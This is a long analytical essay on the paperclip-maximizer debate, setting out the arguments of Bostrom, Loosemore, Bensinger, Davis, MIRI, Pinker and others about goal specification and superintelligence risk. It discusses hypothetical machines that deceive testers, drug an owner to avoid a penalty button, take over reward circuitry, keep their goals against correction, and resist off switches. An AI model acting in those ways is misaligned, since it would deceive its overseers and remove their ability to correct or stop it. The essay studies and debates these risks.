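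Bostrom's choice of example leaves room for Loosemore's objection. If the machine's goal is to make us happy, people's dread of the electrodes should count against using them. The passage works only if "happy" means whatever the code counts as happiness, which may be only activity in one part of the brain. Paperclips mostly avoid this difficulty, because the machine's goal can use the owner's definition of a paperclip and differ from the owner's goals only in how much weight it gives to everything else.

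The suggestion that a machine might pretend also has a drawback, as IEET's summary notes. If a deceptive machine would also behave well in tests, then good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a machine is safe. Anyone who predicts deception can also explain away every successful test, so it is hard to say what would count against the prediction.

One member of the book's reading group thought a better-worded goal would be enough: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. He argued that the machine couldn't achieve this goal in a perverse way, since anything perverse would disturb the world. He knew that programmers don't write goals in English, but he thought that if they can specify "make ten paperclips" in code, they should be able to specify the rest.

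That last step is doubtful. A program could recognise paperclips fairly well by their shape and weight, but "as usual" has no such physical features. Even making ten clips uses up wire and warms the room, so somebody has to specify which changes count. But Petersen's questions about staples and flimsy clips suggest that paperclips are also harder to specify than they look. Anyone who assumes that programmers could manage the clips is already assuming they have considerable skill.

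### A paperclip factory with numbers

Suppose the owner of a small factory has a machine that scores every plan by the number of paperclips it would produce. Buying more wire would yield a million clips, and the machine predicts a 0.1 per cent chance that the owner would object. Melting down every car in the neighbourhood would yield 50 million, and the machine predicts a 99.9 per cent chance that he would object.

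The machine melts down the cars because 50 million paperclips score higher than one million, and the score doesn't include the owner's objection. The machine may still use its prediction that he would object, and might wait until he is on holiday.

The owner's engineer now adds a penalty. If he presses a red button on his desk to show disapproval, the machine loses 100 million points. Each plan's expected score is the number of clips minus the chance that he presses the button times 100 million:

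Buying wire: 1,000,000 − 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 900,000

Melting down the cars: 50,000,000 − 0.999 × 100,000,000 = −49,900,000

The machine buys wire. It knows no more about the owner than it did before, but what it knows now affects the score.

The third plan it considers is to slip the owner a drug that makes him delighted with everything, then melt down the cars. The drug takes time to prepare, so this plan yields only 49 million clips, but the chance that he presses the button falls to one per cent.

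| Plan | Paperclips | Chance he presses the button | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy wire | 1 million | 0.1% | 1 million | 0.9 million |
| Melt down the cars | 50 million | 99.9% | 50 million | −49.9 million |
| Drug the owner, then melt down the cars | 49 million | 1% | 49 million | 48 million |

With the penalty in place, the machine drugs him. A commenter on Bensinger's essay described the same pattern with a button that people press to reward good behaviour. The button works well as long as the machine can't outwit the people pressing it. Later the machine has a motive to tell them it has grown up to be moral, and eventually it turns all the matter it can reach into reward-button circuitry.

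Someone else expected such a machine to ruin itself first, by tampering with the circuit behind the button, then with the memory behind the circuit, and so on until nothing worked. The reply was that the machine would need to keep the circuit in repair and keep people away from it. The outcome depends on whether the machine aims for a high reading now or for as long as possible.

The engineer can do better by basing the penalty on what the owner, as he is today, would say if someone showed him the plan. He would almost certainly object to the drug too. That plan's score then falls to 49 million minus 99.9 million, or −50.9 million, and the machine goes back to buying wire. This is a serious version of Jiro's idea, because the machine's knowledge of the owner now protects him.

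Enough clips can still outweigh the penalty. A plan that he is 99.9 per cent certain to hate will score higher than buying wire if it yields more than 100.8 million clips, which takes about a hundred tonnes of steel. An infinite penalty doesn't help, since even a 0.1 per cent chance of it would make buying wire infinitely bad too. The engineer could instead forbid any plan with more than a one per cent chance that he would object. She would then have to define what counts as showing him a plan, because he might well agree to one described only as "recycling local metal". None of this makes the task hopeless, but she has had to write down several things she would never have had to explain to a human foreman.

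### Is checking part of the goal?

The engineer's rule resembles Loosemore's check, which was meant to stop the machine whenever its plans clashed with the description of its goal. Loosemore argued that the machine wouldn't try to get round the check, because checking was part of the goal.

He was right about that. A machine that ranks plans by what its owner, as he is now, would say about them has no reason to drug him, just as someone who wants to know her weight has no reason to tamper with the scales.

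Loosemore's opponent didn't dispute this. He asked where anyone had said that the machine's goal started out correct, since getting the right goal into the machine was the whole difficulty. Loosemore had put off discussing the insincere machine, but his opponent thought the sincere machine should wait until somebody had solved the "sincere goal" issue. Loosemore replied that he hadn't chosen the scenario, and that if the machine could rewrite its own goal, it might end up with any motive.

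The commenter with the banana robot doubted that anyone could write the check. People judge which departures from a description matter, and a machine would need those judgements built in. A strict check would shut the machine down whenever it tried something new, and a lax one would let some disasters through. The machine might also treat the code as the full description of the goal, and then nothing the code recommended could clash with that goal. In the factory, this would be like defining approval as a button nobody has pressed, and the drug plan would very probably pass.

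### What the reply takes for granted

The table in the factory example is enough to show that, as a matter of logic, a machine can predict an objection almost perfectly and still ignore it, if its choices depend on a score that leaves the objection out. Bensinger's larger conclusion also depends on programmers installing a utility function at the start, and on a seed AI keeping that function unchanged as it grows beyond their control.

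His critic attacked the first of these assumptions. The critic said that people aren't born with a list of what makes others happy, but learn it well enough from smiles and words of approval. A machine could do the same, and its programmers could test its understanding as it learned. Bensinger replied that a superintelligence could seize control of the smiles and the approval, as the factory machine does with its drug. When the critic asked why humans don't do that, Bensinger answered that humans don't use smiles as the standard for their decisions.

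This is a good answer, but it helps the critic too. A child can learn from her grandmother's smile that her grandmother likes a drawing, without being willing to do anything to get a smile. If a machine could likewise treat approval as evidence about what people want, it would gain nothing by faking the approval. Bensinger's objection applies to machines that pursue approval itself, and neither he nor the critic explained how to make a machine treat approval as evidence instead.

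In April 2015 *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, a post on LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky's argument ignored machine learning, the source of much of AI's recent success. It said that programmers no longer designed an AI from scratch but wrote a seed program that learned from its situation and altered its own code. This doesn't show that there is a ghost in the machine, since a learning program still does only what its code and data cause it to do, and Yudkowsky's 2008 post had allowed for what a machine learns through its senses. The objection works better against Bostrom's wording, because if a goal forms during training, there may be no "code that represents this goal" for anyone to have written badly.

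Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, recommended that a machine learn human values in detail and build on them, so it would be unfair to conclude that he wanted programmers to write those values out by hand. He and Bensinger thought learning moved the difficulty to an earlier stage, because somebody would have to set up the learning correctly before the machine became powerful.

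The assumption about the seed mostly concerns the order of events. Bensinger assumed that the machine would get its goal first and come to understand people later, when its programmers could no longer correct the goal. If it understood people well while they could still change its goal, they could use that understanding much as Jiro had hoped. They would have to change the goal before the machine was strong enough to stop them, because by Bostrom's 2003 argument it would have a reason to keep the goal it already had.

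## The dispute over machine design, 2014 to 2015

In March 2014 Loosemore presented *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* at a Stanford symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He had been calling the dopamine story incoherent for over a year. Now he also argued that clever people kept telling it because they all had in mind the same kind of machine, one that nobody had ever got to work at a human level.

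### Two designs for a mind

Loosemore called this kind of machine Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge in symbols for things in the world, such as "wire" or "factory". It combines the symbols into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and uses rules of logic to derive new statements from those it accepts. Its goals are also statements. A planner breaks them down into smaller steps, and a utility function scores the situations they might lead to. The machine may use a neural network for vision, but a programmer who inspected the core could find the goal and read it.

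His alternative was a "swarm relaxation" machine, in which no single element has to represent anything. Each element is a small process that keeps adjusting to the others under weak constraints, which the system can violate when enough other constraints conflict with them. The system "relaxes" by settling into a state that satisfies the constraints as well as possible overall. People seem to read bad handwriting in roughly this way. If a scribbled word could be "ham" or "hum" but comes between "eggs" and "bread" on a shopping list, the reader sees "ham" without having to prove it.

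Loosemore expected the motives of such a machine to settle in the same way as its thoughts. A wish for more paperclips would be one constraint among thousands, and would have to fit with what the machine knew about customers, neighbours and the price of steel. Because the goal would not be stored in a single line of code, a mistake in one line could not ruin it. He compared the design with neural networks, which learn the strengths of their connections through training. He said little about where his own machine's constraints would come from, but if they were also learned through training, its goals would be much closer to learned goals than to installed ones. His objection had grown from a complaint about a story into a claim that the story depends on an installed goal, and that a machine built around one would never become dangerous.

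To support this, Loosemore counted the systems of each design that function at a human level. He found no logical machines and about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, namely people. The lack of logical machines is a fair reason to distrust anyone who claims to know what they will inevitably do. The number of people is less reassuring about swarm relaxation machines, because nobody had built a complete one, as Loosemore acknowledged in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a revised version that he posted on LessWrong in 2015. One reader also pointed out that some people would kill someone for getting in their way, or for fun.

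### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore thought the stories needed one more assumption, which he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that obeys the doctrine can be uncertain and attach probabilities to its conclusions, but it can't consider that its reasoning may have led to a silly one. Once it has concluded that a plan serves its goal, no contrary evidence can change that conclusion.

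He later illustrated this with a superintelligent gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The gardener knows what flamethrowers do to strawberries, can hear the people in the kitchen protesting, and understands its own design well enough to see that bad programming produced the plan. If it goes ahead anyway, it is behaving as if its planner were always right.

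Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would know its reasoning could be wrong, for several reasons. Abstract concepts have blurred edges, so the machine can't be sure it is applying them correctly. New information overturns old, and probabilities contain errors. Changes to the reasoning software can affect its conclusions in unexpected ways. A machine with limited time also has to stop searching, and it might have reached a different answer if it had searched a little longer. So it would know that it was fallible but be unable to act on that knowledge. In the 2015 version, he called this contradiction the heart of his argument.

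Loosemore expected the machine to resolve the contradiction itself. Anyone who came close to building a human-level logical machine would ask it to help redesign itself, and it would report that its reasoning engine was unstable. It would recommend a design that took in as many constraints as possible, and so turn itself into a swarm relaxation machine. The code that checks its plans against the designers' intentions would go in the most secure place available. He stressed that the machine wouldn't need human values to do any of this, because it would only be trying to avoid breaking down.

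One LessWrong commenter asked what "the best way" to redesign itself would mean to such a machine. If it starts with a fixed final goal, the commenter argued, it will choose the design that serves that goal. It could reason with any number of weak constraints and still use them to set up dopamine drips. This seems right. A machine trying to improve its reasoning has a motive to replace the parts that make it reason badly, but its final goal needn't be one of those parts.

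Loosemore also believed that the logical design was too inflexible to produce a machine capable of having this conversation with its builders. If he was right, the design would be harmless because it had failed, and the hoped-for self-repair would never begin.

### Doubting the reasoning and doubting the goal

In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the commenter Furcas agreed that the doctrine was crazy, but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. They had in mind a machine that, in Bensinger's phrase, knows but doesn't care. It revises its beliefs when people protest, and even recognises that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake.

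Another participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* suggested that the assumption was really goal infallibility. If the nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a certain sample as closely as possible, it will take advice on chemistry. But arguments about true happiness or human rights won't persuade it that it has misread its goal, because they have nothing to do with chemistry.

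People can doubt their reasoning without doubting their goals. A chess player who knows she often miscalculates will check her moves twice, but she won't wonder whether she should try to lose. Loosemore's gardener seems to be a counterexample only because readers assume its goal is to get edible strawberries. If it is, the flamethrower is a bad way to get them, and a competent machine would drop the plan. If its goal is only to detach strawberries from plants, what the people in the kitchen have told it is irrelevant to that goal.

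Still, doubt can reach a goal that refers to something the machine might be wrong about. Suppose programmers have managed to give a machine the goal of doing whatever they meant by "make people happy". It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they meant pleasant brain chemistry and a 10 per cent chance that they meant lives people would choose. The drip is worth 100 points on the first reading and minus 500 on the second. Curing diseases is worth 10 points on either. The drip's expected score is

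0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

so the machine starts preparing the drips. Its programmers are horrified and say so. The machine now thinks the two readings equally likely, and the score becomes

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −200

A machine that treats its goal statement as an imperfect description of something else would respond to the protests by stopping the dopamine drip and going back to curing diseases. A machine whose goal is simply the brain chemistry would give the drip the same score before and after the protests. Loosemore's argument therefore works for the first kind of machine, which someone has to build, but not for every machine that knows it can make mistakes.

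A commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* thought a machine could not doubt every one of its goals. If it revises a goal for a reason, that reason must appeal to a higher goal, and either the higher goal is fixed or the same question arises about it. In the example, the fixed goal is to do what the programmers meant. Someone else said more bluntly that programs execute their code.

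That last argument is too hasty. As another participant replied, a paperclip machine that crashes is also executing its code, but nobody would say it had wanted to crash. Whether a goal stays fixed depends on the machine's design. Loosemore's opponents mostly pictured a machine that stores its goal separately from its knowledge, while he pictured one without that separation. But a goal that can change isn't necessarily safe, because it may change for the worse.

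### Was he just redefining superintelligence?

Loosemore replied to Furcas that the doctrine merely summarised what his opponents said openly. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that goal-driven machines would resist being switched off and grab resources. Loosemore reported that, at the symposium, Omohundro had accepted "without hesitation" that the doctrine was implicit in the machines they were all discussing. The thread contains only Loosemore's account of their conversation.

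One participant then noticed that Loosemore had described two different doctrines. In the first, the machine does something stupid because it thinks it is right, while in the second it realises that the thing is stupid and does it anyway. Loosemore saw no substantial difference, said he had meant something close to the second, and blamed his opponents for being vague. But the difference matters a great deal to his argument, because a machine of the second sort has no false belief about its own reliability. It can correctly believe that its programmers made a mistake, that they will hate the result, and that the plan gets the highest score. The contradiction Loosemore called the heart of his argument exists only in the first sort.

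Others accused Loosemore of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which a man claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears of one who does, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would. They said he had simply redefined a superintelligence as something too clever to put people on drips. Loosemore replied that if someone claims a sea slug has bitten off a swimmer's leg, a person who says no sea slug could have done it isn't redefining "sea slug", because a sea slug is tiny and has, as he put it, a mouth made of mucus.

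This is a good defence against the charge, because his claim was a prediction about what a machine with certain defects could do, not a definition. He therefore needed evidence comparable to the slug's mouth. He offered his earlier argument that such a machine would have blundered all through its development. But he now granted that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely" would produce the crazy behaviour in the stories, and disputed only how capable a machine that used them could become.

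A commenter who worked on numerical optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution to a precisely stated problem, offered some evidence on the other side. He said that he regularly found gaps between a problem as he had written it and the problem in reality, and that he could easily imagine software returning an answer that was perfect for the written problem and insane for the real one. He recalled that when the mathematician George Dantzig tried to compute an ideal weight-loss diet, the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's wife, Anne, could laugh off the vinegar, but the commenter worried about computers that carry out their answers before anyone has time to check them. His example shows that a program can be good at searching for solutions while ignoring anything left out of the problem as written, but not that such a program could run the world, which was the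 part Loosemore doubted.

### Safety in numbers

Loosemore's own machine would handle the drip differently. As he described it in the same thread, it would first check whether a plan gave people choices or forced something on them. If the plan involved force, the machine would ask a sample of people what they thought. At the first sign of objections it would ask everyone, and it would never force the plan on anyone who objected.

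The commenter who had asked about "the best way" wanted to know how the machine would recognise force, since a sufficiently persuasive message can manipulate someone without touching them. Loosemore replied that a swarm relaxation machine would automatically put manipulation in the right category, because manipulation involves deception, deception is connected with harm, and harm with unfriendliness. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because the machine's concept of force might match ours in many examples but differ in some important case, and people might not be able to tell. Yudkowsky's smiley network had the same problem with pictures instead of ideas.

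Loosemore thought the number of constraints would keep the machine from approving of something monstrous, because thousands of them would have to fail at once and independently of each other. This argument is powerful if the failures are independent. Suppose a machine checks eleven signs of whether a plan is harmful and goes with the majority, and each sign is wrong one time in ten. If the signs fail independently, the majority will be wrong only about once in 3,400 plans. But if all eleven depend on the same faulty examples, they may fail together, and the majority could be wrong as often as one time in ten. Everything a machine learned from one body of text and pictures might share the gaps in that material. Loosemore asserted that the constraints would fail independently but didn't show how his design would ensure this.

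Nobody else could check this, because he kept most of the design out of print. He said that the mechanisms that made his machine safe would also make it extremely powerful. Withholding the design may have been responsible, but it left readers comparing a design they could criticise in detail with one they had to take largely on trust.

### Davis and the admirable dead

Loosemore wanted to persuade the public as well as researchers. He complained in the version of his essay that IEET published that the doom stories were doing enormous damage to the public perception of AI. In October 2014, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who later wrote a book with Gary Marcus, made a related objection in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His objection did not rely on a theory of swarms.

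Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, praised Bostrom's survey of the routes to superintelligence but disliked much of the rest. He thought Bostrom had made intelligence look easy and ethics look nearly impossible. Bostrom's point that moral terms would have to be defined in machine operations and memory addresses reminded Davis of 1960s arguments that machines could never be intelligent. Bostrom had also used the difficulty of computer vision to suggest how hard ethics would be, although he assumed AI researchers would solve vision.

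Davis considered understanding ordinary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that a machine would need this understanding to follow a story, and certainly to manipulate people, since anyone who seems completely amoral is at a disadvantage in dealing with others. He found it hard to see why, if a machine can understand human morality, getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult.

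He suggested that programmers pick a collection of admirable dead people and tell the machine not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine would know all about them from reading their biographies on the web. They have to be dead because Bostrom would predict that the machine would tamper with the opinions of living people.

The proposal has merits. Children learn partly from admirable examples, and anyone can understand the rule. It also deals with the factory owner and his drug, because a drug can't change whether Abraham Lincoln would have approved of melting down the neighbours' cars. Davis intended it as a minimum standard that would stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving us, not as a guide to everyday decisions or a contribution to moral philosophy.

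Davis also thought it dangerous to let a machine look for some deeper morality, as Bostrom hoped, because it might decide, like the king in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are vermin. He said he would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. But 1700 is a poor choice, since many admired people then accepted slavery, and it shows how much depends on who chooses the dead people whose views would guide the machine. A careful choice could avoid that problem, but it is harder to know what people who died long ago would have thought of a plan involving technology they never imagined.

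### The reply from MIRI

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* compared Davis's argument with Loosemore's and distinguished understanding human morality from being motivated by it, which Davis had conflated. A person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them, and a machine could understand human morality in the same way. Davis's example of a manipulator shows why a machine would need to understand morality, but not why it would be good, since a con man also has to know what his victims consider decent.

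MIRI also disputed the comparison with vision, arguing that programmers needn't solve every problem before they build a generally intelligent machine. They could build a blind one and ask it to work out how to see. Anyone can check whether it is getting better at visual puzzles, but people disagree about what progress in ethics would look like. A machine that gets ethics wrong may be just as powerful as one that gets it right, so its failures won't necessarily force it to improve.

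Davis's proposal also faced Bensinger's problem with the seed AI. MIRI imagined a machine whose goal was to do what Gandhi would want. Programmers who write this goal early have to define "Gandhi" and "want" themselves. If they wait until the machine can work out what Gandhi would want, they need a simpler safeguard in the meantime.

MIRI found the use of dead people interesting, and noted that Bostrom had endorsed a general version of the idea, in which the machine's values refer to something at a particular time, so the machine can't change them by interfering. But there might still be loopholes, and the programmers would still have to make sure the machine let people correct it and kept its values as it rewrote itself.

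Davis had partly anticipated the problem of timing. He admitted that his rule was "completely impossible" until a machine had very powerful understanding, but replied that Bostrom's solutions had the same defect. He was willing to wait because he didn't expect a machine to go quickly from human intelligence to near-omnipotence. A machine that runs ten times faster, he wrote, can only do what a slower one would do in ten times as long. MIRI answered that saving time was the worry, since a machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. It allowed that experiments might slow the machine down, for example if it had to build a particle accelerator first. If MIRI was right, people might have only an afternoon to give an intelligent machine its rule and see whether it obeyed, rather than the years they might have if Davis was right.

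### No blank cheque

Davis also recommended safeguards to the people who would build these machines. Conventional programs that engineers understand well should control the power grid and nuclear weapons. Every robot should contain an off switch that it can't reach, connected if necessary to a small grenade. Nobody should give a program "a blank check" to use up everything on Earth, whether to make paperclips or to prove a theorem.

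These precautions depend on engineers having the sense to take them, rather than on the machine understanding anyone. They also depend on the off switch remaining effective when the machine can talk people out of using it. MIRI thought shutdown buttons would need the same further work as the proposal for dead advisers. Davis wasn't sure that good sense would be enough. He conceded that a foolish or malicious person might create a superintelligence with no moral sense and control of its own off switch, and he had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

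## The popular version, 2015 to 2019

Davis trusted engineers to fit an off switch and to avoid giving the machine unlimited authority. Over the next five years the same trust in engineers reached a much larger audience, mostly through the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. He found it incredible that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be careless enough to let it ruin them, and he showed little interest in how anyone might write "happiness" in code.

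### Alpha males and food processors

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Yudkowsky used his answer to retell the smiley story. Pinker's answer, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), argued that people who fear clever machines are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto them. He wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". Humans combine intelligence with a taste for dominating others because both evolved in the same competitive primates, he argued, and a machine that engineers designed needn't have that taste.

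The alpha-male argument is a fair answer to films in which robots rise up against their masters, but the paperclip maximizer seeks wire to make paperclips, not power for its own sake. Pinker asked why a machine would want to disable its safeguards. Bostrom had already given a reason that doesn't depend on a desire to dominate, which is that a machine makes fewer paperclips when it is off. The alpha-male argument is not one of the four versions of the objection.

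The same short essay contains an early version of the objection that no one would build such a machine. Pinker found it hard to believe that roboticists wouldn't add safeguards as they went along, using the common sense that went into food processors and table saws. He argued that progress in AI was slow and that people would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He also considered a villain who wanted to cause a disaster. That person would have to be both murderous and brilliant, recruit a competent team that kept the plan secret, and then avoid detection and bad luck. Pinker didn't discuss whether a machine would understand what we meant, or whether a single-minded machine would count as intelligent.

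Two years later the science writer Michael Shermer quoted the alpha-male passage with approval. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, blamed many doomsday stories on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. His argument isn't one of the four versions either, for the same reason.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski addressed the paperclip maximizer more directly in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He rejected the orthogonality thesis because he expected complex minds to have complex motives, and thought this might even be part of what it means to be intelligent. He suggested that a real paperclip maximizer would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips. This is a mild version of the objection that a maximizer would be stupid, but it also makes a prediction. The prediction is the part worth arguing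 about, because if complex minds do pick up other interests, the maximizer will be distracted whether or not we call it intelligent.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017, written in 2016) that people were worrying about the wrong machines, and that the danger comes from those that are too dumb. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but couldn't move the pieces on a board. People see a victory like that, credit the machine with a general intelligence it lacks, and may then trust a diagnostic program with a disease it doesn't cover. Bundy doesn't discuss paperclips or use any of the four versions. Unlike Loosemore, who thought dumb AIs could not threaten humanity, Bundy thought one could if people were stupid enough to let it fire weapons of mass destruction by itself.

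### One paragraph in *Enlightenment Now*

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that life has been getting better for most people, and in one chapter he considers what might end that improvement. Popular Science published an adaptation of that chapter, *We're told to fear robots*, which includes the passage on paperclips.

Pinker begins with the alpha-male argument, then attacks the idea that intelligence is a potion that can solve any problem. He thinks it is a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of how to do one particular thing, and that any system has to acquire such knowledge by dealing with the world one domain at a time. After these two arguments, he turns to machines that do harm by pursuing a goal people gave them. One floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, and another turns everything into paperclips. Three more examples are the dopamine drips,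 the jars and the smileys from the older debate.

Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises he considers absurd. The first is that people could design an all-powerful machine yet be so "moronic" as to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the machine could work out how to transmute elements yet be so "imbecilic" as to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He adds that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of interpreting what a speaker intends.

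That paragraph contains all four versions of the objection. Pinker's claim that people would test the machine before handing over control is the never-built version. His claim that no machine could be so brilliant and so imbecilic at once is what Hibbard said about the smileys, and it is close to Loosemore's incoherence version. The remark about conflicting goals is the stupidity version. The inference version, which Jiro had defended through a long thread, appears only in the sentence about a speaker's intentions. Pinker illustrates it with an example from the television comedy *Get Smart*, in which a robot told to kill the light shoots it with a pistol.

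The paperclip story doesn't refute itself, because its premises don't contradict each other. People who are superb at one part of a job are often careless about another, and the people who design a machine may not be the ones who decide when to switch it on. In Bostrom's story, the machine takes over the universe without anyone putting it in charge. In the seed AI story, the programmers don't need to be able to design an all-powerful machine, because they write a limited program that improves itself.

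Pinker had rejected that route earlier in the chapter, using an argument from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. Naam imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip to run on. Somebody would still have to manufacture the chip, in plants that need vast amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and rooms with airlocks. If Naam is right, a machine would grow more powerful slowly and in public, and people would have many chances to test it. So the premise about people looks absurd mainly to someone who already agrees with Pinker about how quickly AI would become more powerful. Davis and MIRI had disagreed about the same question in 2014.

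Pinker's own examples count against his premise about the machine. He describes the AI of the day as a set of idiot savants. A program that writes captions for photographs had labelled an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac, and a program that had mastered a game could fail when the scoring rules changed slightly. A machine evidently can be both brilliant and imbecilic. Pinker could reply that idiot savants are too narrow to conquer anything, and he may be right. But that is Loosemore's prediction about what a defective machine could achieve, and it needs evidence, whereas a contradiction in the scenario itself would not.

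The charge of "misunderstanding" applies to the robot with the pistol, and perhaps to the drips, but not to the paperclip maximizer. An intelligent machine's skill at interpreting language therefore doesn't explain why it would stop making paperclips, as Bensinger had already told Jiro.

### Are goals part of intelligence?

Pinker repeats his claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence, explaining that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. A few paragraphs later, he says that weighing goals is intelligence. The first claim is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to show that a paperclip maximizer is possible.

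Pinker uses the idea that intelligence doesn't determine goals to reassure people about AI. He says an artificial mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. But the same reasoning seems to allow for an ingenious machine that gives up everything to make paperclips.

Whether the two statements clash depends on whose goals are supposed to conflict. The machine's goal of making more paperclips conflicts with our goal of staying alive, which the machine doesn't share. If the machine has to give weight to our goals to count as intelligent, then some goals are part of intelligence, and Pinker can't also say that goals are extraneous to it.

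The most charitable way to reconcile them is to separate a system's goals from its skill in pursuing them. Engineers give a dam's controller two goals, managing the water level and protecting the town. The controller needs intelligence to achieve both as well as possible.

Suppose that opening the gates fully would bring the water to within one centimetre of the target but flood 200 homes, while opening them partway would leave it 30 centimetres too high and flood none. A controller that counts only centimetres opens the gates fully. If the engineers also count every flooded home as one point of damage, the same as a centimetre, the two options cost

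fully open: 1 + 200 × 1 = 201

partway: 30

and the controller opens the gates partway. If they count a flooded home as only a tenth of a point, fully opening the gates costs 1 + 200 × 0.1 = 21, and the controller floods the town.

The controller makes no mistake in any of these cases. In the last one, it weighs two conflicting goals perfectly, and 200 families still lose their carpets. Pinker is right that engineers couldn't build a highly intelligent controller without the skill of weighing goals, since that skill is much of what makes it intelligent, but they could still forget a goal or give it the wrong weight.

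His 2015 essay supports this reading. In it he dismissed the worry that a machine might be so good at one of the goals "programmed into it", such as obtaining energy, that it would override others, such as human safety. He assumed that the engineers had programmed in both. On that assumption, his remark about conflicting goals is sensible, because a machine that kept sacrificing one of its goals to another, contrary to the weights it gave them, would be doing its job badly.

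The remark about speakers can be read the same way. A machine built to carry out requests would use its intelligence to interpret them well, but people would still have to build it that way.

On this reading, Pinker's argument is consistent with what he said before, but most of its parts are no longer independent. The machine's intelligence protects us only if its builders gave it the right goals in roughly the right proportions, and he thinks they would because sensible people test things. The paragraph in *Enlightenment Now* seems to make four separate objections to the story, but on its most consistent reading, three of them depend on the claim that no one would build such a machine.

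His examples also differ in where the goal comes from, though he doesn't remark on it. People give the machine the paperclip goal, and one can reasonably ask why anybody would, but the machine learns the smiley goal without anyone choosing it. That no sane person would choose to fill the galaxy with smileys therefore doesn't rule out the second case. Testing still matters there, because testers might catch the machine preferring a drawing to a face before it controlled anything. So the part of the "no one would build it" objection that says people wouldn't choose a mad goal applies only to goals they install, while the part that says they would test a machine first also applies to learned goals, provided the tests reveal what the machine has learned.

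### "Artificially stupid"

Pinker's best-known line on the subject comes from *Steven Pinker*, an email interview that Quillette published on 20 April 2018. Elon Musk had responded to Pinker's views by distinguishing the narrow AI in cars from a general AI that might be many millions of times more powerful, and the editors asked Pinker whether this distinction changed his mind.

Pinker said that general AI was probably an incoherent concept. In any case, he argued, a system would be "artificially stupid", not artificially intelligent, if it "monomaniacally" pursued one goal, such as making paperclips, while oblivious to every other goal, such as not turning people into paperclips. He said such a system was unlike anything a technologically sophisticated society would "ever invent and empower".

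Pinker's answer to Musk is odd, because Musk was talking about power, and calling a machine stupid doesn't make it less powerful. In the same answer, Pinker says that intelligence has to be defined relative to goals and the knowledge needed to attain them. By that definition, a machine built to make paperclips would be highly intelligent if it managed to fill the solar system with them.

"Oblivious" could mean that the machine hasn't noticed that people object to becoming paperclips, or that it has noticed and doesn't care. Loosemore's prediction that it would blunder elsewhere may apply in the first case, but in the second, "stupid" only describes what we think of its goal.

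The interview leaves out the testing and the speaker's intentions, both of which were in the book. It mostly gives the stupidity version of the objection, and adds the version that no one would build the machine only in a subordinate clause at the end. That clause makes two claims, one about inventing the machine and one about empowering it, since a society could do the first without the second. Pinker gives no separate reason for either, which is understandable in a short answer by email.

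### The guard on the Cuisinart

In January 2019, Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, attacked Pinker's book in Salon. Much of *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019) concerns quotations that Pinker allegedly took out of context. The part about AI makes three complaints relevant to the paperclip maximizer.

Pinker had called the feared disaster the "Robopocalypse". Torres found the word misleading because no serious expert expects an uprising of robots; they fear losing control of a very powerful technology. Pinker had also listed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, among the experts who doubt that AI poses an existential threat. Russell is one of the best-known people warning of that threat, and when Torres wrote to him, he agreed that the description was incorrect. Pinker had also written that, as far as he knew, nobody was running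 a project to build a general AI. Torres, drawing on the risk researcher Seth Baum, answered that there were at least 45 such projects, including one at Harvard.

The last complaint is the strongest against the claim that nobody would build a paperclip maximizer, because that claim rests partly on the idea that nobody is trying to build anything so general. Pinker had called such a project commercially dubious and barely coherent. The forty-five projects show that people may want to build what an outside observer thinks they have no reason to build, though they don't prove that any will succeed, still less that one will produce a paperclip maximizer.

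The biologist Jerry Coyne asked Pinker for a response and posted the resulting letter on his website, Why Evolution Is True. Pinker protested that Torres had defended the idea of an AI threat only by appealing to people who agreed with it. He didn't mention the 45 projects. His complaint is a largely fair description of the Salon article, in which Torres declares that Pinker's criticisms miss the mark and then quotes experts who agree. Torres replied under the letter that the article was meant to send readers to a longer and more substantive critique.

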